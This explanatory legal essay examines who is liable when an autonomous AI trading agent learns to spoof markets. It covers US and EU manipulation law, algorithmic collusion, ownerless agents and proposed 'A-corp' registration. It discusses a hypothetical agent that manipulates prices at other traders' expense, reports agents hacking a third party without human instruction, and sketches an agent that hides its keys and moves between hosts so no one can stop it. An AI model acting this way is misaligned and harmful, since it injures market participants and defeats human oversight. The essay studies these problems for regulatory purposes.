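An identifier and a log can connect an order to a principal, but they don't establish whether that principal, or anyone else, is legally responsible for it. Under US law, liability for market manipulation mostly depends on intent, so if an agent learned to manipulate by itself, there might be nobody to hold liable.

Suppose a customer deposits $20,000 with a broker, connects an agent built by another company and asks it for steady profits from small trades. The agent learns to spoof, as trading programs have done in simulations. It finds that displaying sell orders in a thinly traded fund lets it buy at a lower price, and it cancels those orders once it has bought. To sell at a higher price, it displays buy orders and then cancels them. In a month it does this 60 times and makes $6,000 at other traders' expense. The customer never asked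 for this and has looked only at the account balance.

### The customer

A customer who authorises an AI agent to trade is bound by its trades and cannot refuse to pay for the shares it buys. US law on electronic contracts recognises deals that software makes without human review, as long as the software's actions are legally attributable to somebody.

The customer's guilt is harder to establish, because it often depends on state of mind. In futures markets, the Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades, and the CFTC interprets this as requiring more than recklessness. In share markets, the SEC often relies on a general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that this rule requires scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts generally also accept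 recklessness, meaning that the danger of misleading others was so obvious that the trader must have been aware of it. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that scienter is harder to analyse when no individual formed the relevant intent.

Using software to trade has never been a defence in itself. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Chicago jury convicted the high-frequency trader Michael Coscia in November 2015 under the futures law's anti-spoofing provision. A program placed Coscia's orders, but its designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. The customer in the example gave no such instruction.

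If the broker sends a warning after the fortieth episode, a customer who reads it and leaves the agent running would find it much harder to deny recklessness over the remaining 20 episodes. The SEC used a broker's warnings in this way against Cerisano. Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so leaving the email unopened would not help a customer who suspected the truth.

The SEC can bring one important charge without proving scienter, because the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough under part of section 17(a) of the Securities Act. The relevant clause covers practices that deceive purchasers, so it fits the agent's sales at inflated prices better than its purchases at depressed ones. To prove negligence, the SEC would have to show that a reasonable customer would have checked the agent's orders, which may be difficult if the developer advertised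 the agent as needing no supervision.

If the customer did nothing wrong, even recovering the $6,000 is complicated. A US court can order an innocent person to hand over the proceeds of someone else's violation, but here there may be no violator.

### The developer

The developer did not place the orders, so a regulator would probably accuse it of aiding the person who did. For a securities violation, the SEC must show that another person broke the law and that the developer knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help. If the customer lacked scienter, there may be no violation that the developer could have aided.

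Prosecutors have struggled to convict a software developer even when the user was guilty. In 2018 they charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a custom program for the spoofer Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury deadlocked on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019. The developer of a general-purpose agent is further removed from the offence than Thakkar was, because it did not build the agent for a particular spoofer.

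But a developer may learn things that no customer or broker can. If agents at 30 brokers start to display and cancel orders in the same sequence, each broker sees only a few odd accounts, while the developer may receive complaints from all 30. If the developer keeps selling the same version, it is in a similar position to a customer who ignores a warning.

A developer could also have duties as an investment adviser. US law defines an adviser broadly, as someone paid to advise others about securities, but the Supreme Court has excluded publishers of impersonal advice. It would be hard to call an agent's advice impersonal if the agent trades for one customer based on that customer's savings and goals. Registration would bring duties of care and loyalty to the client, and the SEC can enforce some of these without proving scienter. These duties would not directly protect the traders who lost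 money to the spoofing, which benefited the client.

Product liability law is little help to those traders, because it mainly covers injuries and property damage. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software but still excludes purely financial losses.

### The broker and the venue

A broker's supervisory duties do not depend on anyone's intent. Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker whose connection carries orders to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, enforce credit limits and comply with trading rules. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty under the rule for inadequate controls.

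FINRA requires brokers to supervise their business, and in 2024 it reminded them that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A broker cannot avoid these duties through its terms of service, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act. Robinhood tells customers that it does not supervise or audit outside agents. That disclaimer may affect a private dispute over a customer's losses, but it does not remove Robinhood's duties as a broker.

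The disclaimer may still matter where a duty depends on the broker's own conduct. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, for instance, applies when a broker recommends a trade. If the customer chose an outside agent and the agent chose the trade, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. This argument would be weaker if the broker had built the agent.

The duty to supervise also requires only reasonable precautions. Sixty rounds of displayed and cancelled orders in one account should trigger even a simple surveillance rule, so a broker that missed them would have a poor defence. If the agent had used two brokers, each could have had good controls and still missed the scheme.

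The exchange does not normally have a direct relationship with the customer. It enforces its rules against its members, the brokers, and US courts generally protect exchanges from private claims over how they do so. But some of these rules are well suited to agents. Since 2016, several exchanges and FINRA have had rules against "disruptive quoting", which they define as a frequent pattern:

1. A trader enters several orders on one side of the market.
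2. Supply and demand in the share change.
3. The trader enters an order on the other side, and it trades.
4. The trader cancels the original orders.

The definition does not mention intent. After an expedited hearing, the exchange can order its member to stop the pattern or to stop giving a client access. Under US law, the exchange can therefore halt the agent in the example without determining anyone's intent. US law requires proof of a mental state mainly to punish someone for fraud or manipulation.

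### Effects without intent in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which covers shares and many other financial instruments, defines manipulation much as MiCA does for crypto-assets, with no explicit intent requirement. The definition specifically covers orders that algorithms place or cancel. A legitimate reason is a defence only if the order also conforms to a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted, and few such practices exist.

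The customer's agent probably broke this prohibition the first time it lowered the best offer with orders it was going to cancel. National regulators must be able to fine an individual at least €5 million for manipulation, though they have to consider the person's degree of responsibility. Some countries also require fault before imposing a fine. EU law requires criminal penalties only for serious cases of intentional manipulation.

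| Party | Main duty under EU law | Does it depend on intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Not to place orders that mislead the market | Not under the basic prohibition, but yes for the criminal offence |
| Developer | Usually none under market-abuse law, unless it also trades or manages customers' portfolios | Depends on its role |
| Broker | To monitor orders, report suspicious ones and control clients' direct access to the market | No |
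| Venue | To monitor trading, report suspicions and require members to test their algorithms | No |

An effects test makes it easier to hold the customer liable, but doesn't necessarily make the customer more to blame. Azzutti and his co-authors, who study financial law and computer science, doubt that the current rules would work well. Azzutti and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that legal tests of both intent and causation can fail when applied to opaque, self-learning traders. A regulator can show that the agent's orders moved the price, but may be unable to show which decision by the developer or customer led the agent to place them.

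### Why collusion without an agreement is usually lawful

The US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which include knowing cooperation short of an agreement. Neither prohibits a firm from watching its rivals' prices and responding to them sensibly. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to begin a lawsuit under the Sherman Act, and that the plaintiff must also allege facts that suggest an agreement.

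The main reason is that a court would struggle to say what the firms should have done instead. The two dealers in the first section, for example, each kept a four-cent gap between their buying and selling prices. A judge could order them not to talk to each other, but it would be strange to order each of them to set prices as if the other did not exist. Otherwise, the judge would have to choose the correct gap and adjust it as conditions changed, which would make the court a price regulator.

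This argument is weaker for software. A regulator could require a firm to retrain a program that punishes rivals, or to remove rivals' past prices from its inputs. In Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, removing the previous price ended the collusion. Such an order would be far more specific than telling a person to stop thinking about competitors. But it would require a new rule, because there is no agreement for a court to prohibit.

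Messages between agents could change the result. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's highest court considered a booking system that had sent travel agencies a notice about capping discounts. It held that an agency that knew of the notice could be presumed to have colluded unless it publicly distanced itself or otherwise rebutted the presumption. If a trading agent read a rival's proposal to keep prices high but its owner never saw it, a court would have to decide whether to treat the owner as having known about the proposal.

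Competitors' use of a common supplier may also help show that they agreed with each other. The US Justice Department sued the rental software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords shared private data with a system that helped them set rents. RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025. Customers who merely use the same trading model have not agreed with each other, but the case for an agreement would be stronger if they knew that the supplier was pooling their private orders to raise everyone's profits.

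### Are existing duties enough?

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, believes that the principles behind existing law are suited to AI. In his May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He said that the SEC would not choose firms' models for them, because rules written around today's technology would become outdated. He gave the example of electronic trading in the 1990s, when the SEC first dealt with new systems through individual letters and wrote a general framework once it understood the market better.

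This approach has worked well for technology that firms use themselves. Knight could not escape responsibility by blaming its software, and a broker that builds its own trading agent should not be able to either. The approach also lets honest firms follow the same rules whether a person or a program chose the trade.

In the example case, the broker provides the account, the developer provides the model, and the customer connects the two. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) argues that Atkins's principle does not establish which of them deployed the tool. Atkins acknowledges a similar problem on blockchains, where a single program can do the work of a broker, an exchange and a clearing agency. He wants the SEC to consider how its definitions of brokers and dealers apply there.

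On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked Atkins to settle these questions for agents. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published, contains 13 questions. Several concern the allocation of responsibility:

- What liability do developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors?
- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
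- Does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce the broker's obligations?
- Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as order limits, approval procedures and transaction logs?

The letter argues that brokers disclaim control of the agents while AI developers operate largely outside securities regulation. Each can then say that another party is responsible, and retail investors may reasonably expect protections that nobody is providing. The letter also asks whether agents trained on similar data could make similar trades, and whether the SEC has enough authority to address these issues or needs new legislation.

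The members asked for answers by 31 July. According to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the SEC had not replied publicly by 13 August. It was not necessarily ignoring the issue. Agencies often answer such letters late or privately, and the signatories belong to the minority party and cannot compel an answer.

Defined duties would be particularly useful for the developer, because it can often prevent harm most cheaply. A standard way to think about negligence is that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

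B < p · L

Here, B is the cost of the precaution, p is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would learn to spoof and cause $6,000 of losses. A customer who checked every order could prevent an expected loss of only $6, which would not justify even an hour's work. A developer with 100,000 customers faces about 100 such agents and $600,000 of losses. If $200,000 of testing would catch half of them, it would prevent $300,000 of losses, so the developer should pay for the testing. Under current law, it may have little reason to, because most of the losses fall on strangers.

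A broker is also well placed to prevent harm because it sees the orders and can stop them. A sensible division would make the developer responsible for testing the model, the broker for monitoring the account, and the customer for the instructions they gave and any warnings they ignored. The agent could still manipulate the market even if all three took reasonable care.

### What could replace intent?

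In Davis Polk's five-article series *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm, argues that defining each firm's duties better would not be enough. According to Davis Polk's summary of the second article, securities law attributes conduct to people and then assesses their intent and control. An agent that plans and acts for long periods without human direction conflicts with both steps. Manipulation law is especially hard to apply because it has always been built around "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", as Hall puts it in Davis Polk's account of the third article. He wants Congress to act promptly rather than allow trial-and-error enforcement again, as it did with crypto.

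Hall returned to the issue in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, after OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction. Hall considers how regulators could respond to a similar event in share trading and whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind the offence. Goldstein has a similar concern about collusion by learning programs.

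The gap is widest in criminal law. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025) reports that federal enforcement officials consider their existing powers adequate, but questions this because scienter usually separates innocent conduct from crime. It would be unjust to imprison a customer for a strategy they never knew about, so the case for a substitute for scienter is much stronger for fines, repayment and trading bans than for prison.

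One possible substitute is to presume responsibility and let the defendant rebut it. The FAIRR Act, a 2023 US Senate bill, would have made anyone who deployed an AI model liable for the model's violations unless that person had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A regulator would not have to prove what happened inside the model. The defendant would instead produce its tests and monitoring records, which it can do more easily than the regulator can. But the bill's reference to deployment raises the three-party problem again, and a small developer might be unable to afford the records that a large one keeps routinely.

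A test based only on effects would be simpler but could catch legitimate trading. Honest dealers cancel most of their orders, and a large order can move the price whether or not its owner wants it filled. Intent separates a spoofer from a trader who changed their mind, so any test that drops intent needs another way to tell them apart.

Behavioural evidence, such as the replay test in the previous section, could preserve the distinction that courts now draw using intent, without requiring them to decide whether software has a mind. A law could prohibit orders whose main function is to move the price in favour of an order on the other side, and use replays to define that function. This would work only if the firm had kept the right version of the agent, and it would be expensive for a $6,000 case.

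In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl favour rules that apply before trading starts as well as after harm occurs. Firms would face stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI, from design to deployment. This reduces the need to prove a guilty state of mind later, because a firm that skipped a required test has already broken a rule. However, the tests can become a formality if an agent continues to learn after passing them.

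### The CFTC looks for the customer

The CFTC held a public forum on AI and agentic finance on 28 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), one of its two sessions was to consider whether the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents make transactions for market participants, and what applying them would involve.

CFTC chairman Selig gave the example of a household appliance that earns rewards on ether and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked whether its developer would have to register, who would be responsible for what it did, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and its financial role.

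The appliance is a harder case than the brokerage account because a broker has checked its customer's identity and can give it to the regulator, while the appliance might trade directly from a wallet. Its owner may never have thought of themselves as a trader. The developer may be the only company publicly identified with the product, so a regulator would have reason to want the developer registered even if it never sees a trade.

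Selig also noted possible benefits, including better risk management for small businesses, and warned that similar models might trade alike. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He raised the problem of finding the customer but did not commit the CFTC to a particular solution.

### When nobody owns the agent

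US courts have dealt with crypto software whose developers said they had given up control of it. Neither of the two leading cases involved an AI agent, but they suggest who the defendants would be if one did.

The first case concerned bZeroX, a company that ran a blockchain platform for leveraged trading. In 2021 it transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote with tokens on how to run the software. The group later became Ooki DAO. One founder had told members that the transfer would help protect the project from regulators. The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trading and failing to register or check customers' identities. The agency served the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum.

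In June 2023, a federal court in California ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website shut down. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the court ruled by default, without a full trial of the CFTC's arguments. The case also does not show how a court would establish what a DAO intended, because none of the violations required scienter.

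In 2024, another California judge allowed an investor's claims to proceed against Lido DAO as a general partnership, and against three large investment firms that had allegedly helped run it. Partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts, so anyone who votes on how a shared trading agent behaves may risk losing more than the tokens they hold.

Tornado Cash, the mixer, went further than Ooki in removing human control. In 2020, its developers made some of its programs unchangeable, so nobody could stop them or prevent others from using them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 under a law that lets it block foreign-owned property. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers because the unchangeable programs, which nobody could own or control, were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

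The ruling did not protect the people who built the service. In August 2025, a jury convicted co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but deadlocked on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. When authorities cannot act against software, they look for people who launched it, ran part of it or profited from it.

An ownerless trading agent would combine parts of both cases. It might hold its keys in a secure chip whose owner could not read them, and pay for its computing out of trading profits. Nobody could then withdraw its money or change its instructions. In June 2026, academics at IC3, a university blockchain research group, warned about autonomous agents that cannot be stopped.

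Such an agent would still depend on others for computers to run on, and if a company owns its model, that company can refuse service. The issuers of the main dollar-linked coins can freeze tokens at a given address, so an agent that keeps its savings in those coins could lose them within hours. An agent that holds only ether, uses a freely available model and can move between hosts has fewer weak points.

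Prosecutors can also bring a case against property instead of a person, and US authorities have seized large amounts of bitcoin this way. They don't have to find an owner, but they still have to prove an underlying offence. If the agent learned to manipulate by itself, the government would again face the question of intent. A person who launches an agent and deliberately destroys the means of stopping it seems a better target. Even if they don't know what the agent will do, they know that nobody can intervene if it causes harm, which is at least good evidence of recklessness.

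### Registered companies that answer for agents

Arbel and colleagues propose that agents should act through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Unlike many US companies, it would have to disclose its owners.

The system would work roughly as follows:

1. An owner registers an A-corp and gives an AI manager its private key.
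2. A public registry stores the matching public key, the owner's identity and any limits on what the A-corp's agents may do.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or trading venue checks each agent's credential against the registry before dealing with it.
5. The law treats anything done with a valid credential as the A-corp's own act.

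Under the fifth step, an A-corp could not excuse itself by saying that one of its agents had gone rogue, because the law would not recognise the agent as separate from the A-corp. An ordinary company, by contrast, can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside their job. It would also not matter whether 17 copies of a model counted as one agent or 17. The other party to a trade would see the A-corp's credential but not normally its owner's name, which investigators could obtain when needed.

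Arbel and colleagues argue that fining an A-corp would influence its agents as well as its owners. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and a fine takes away both. A capable AI manager would therefore avoid violations and supervise the agents below it, even if it did not care about the law. A-corps with poor controls would lose their resources and disappear.

Fines could more plausibly influence some agents than others. A language model given information about a fine could take it into account. A Q-learning program trained only on trading profits has no entry in its table that represents a fine. Its developer would have to add penalties to the training, so responsibility would return to a person.

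Owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they had put into the A-corp but not their other savings. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage people to register, and that it is fair when the owner could not have prevented the harm. Limited liability could also make manipulation cheap. Suppose an A-corp has $10,000, makes $20,000 from spoofing and pays the profit to its owner. If the chance of getting caught is one in four and the authorities can take only what the company still holds, the expected penalty is $2,500.

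Courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and limited liability does not protect an owner who directs wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these doctrines aggressively to A-corps and are open to unlimited liability if limited liability works badly. For trading, a minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would be more direct, because victims would not have to prove that the owner was at fault.

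An A-corp would not solve the problem of missing intent either. Courts determine what an ordinary company intended by looking at the people who acted for it, and no people act for an A-corp run by agents. The A-corp could pay damages under rules that do not require intent, but a manipulation charge would still need one of the substitutes for intent discussed above.

Some people would register voluntarily, since a seller with a registered identity and visible assets is easier to trust. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough:

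- **Strangers.** People harmed by an agent often never chose to deal with it. A trader who sold too cheaply because of a fake order had no chance to check the credential behind it.
- **Deception.** An agent could present a false credential, and without legal penalties there would be little to discourage this.
- **Complicity.** Some buyers and sellers want anonymity for both sides. Someone who sells wash trading has no reason to demand identification from a client.
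- **Wilful blindness.** Checking costs money and may drive away customers, and a business that never checks can later say it did not know.

They therefore propose duties on both sides of a transaction. Agents that take significant economic actions would have to be registered, and businesses would have to check their credentials, much as banks check customers' identities. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A lighter version would start with high-risk fields such as finance.

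Like mandatory identifiers, such a law would reach brokers but not blockchain exchanges that no company controls. Arbel and colleagues expect that agents would still register to use US markets and buy computing power, and that other countries could recognise each other's registrations. But a manipulator who trades only on a blockchain and runs the model on their own computer does not need to use US markets or buy computing power.
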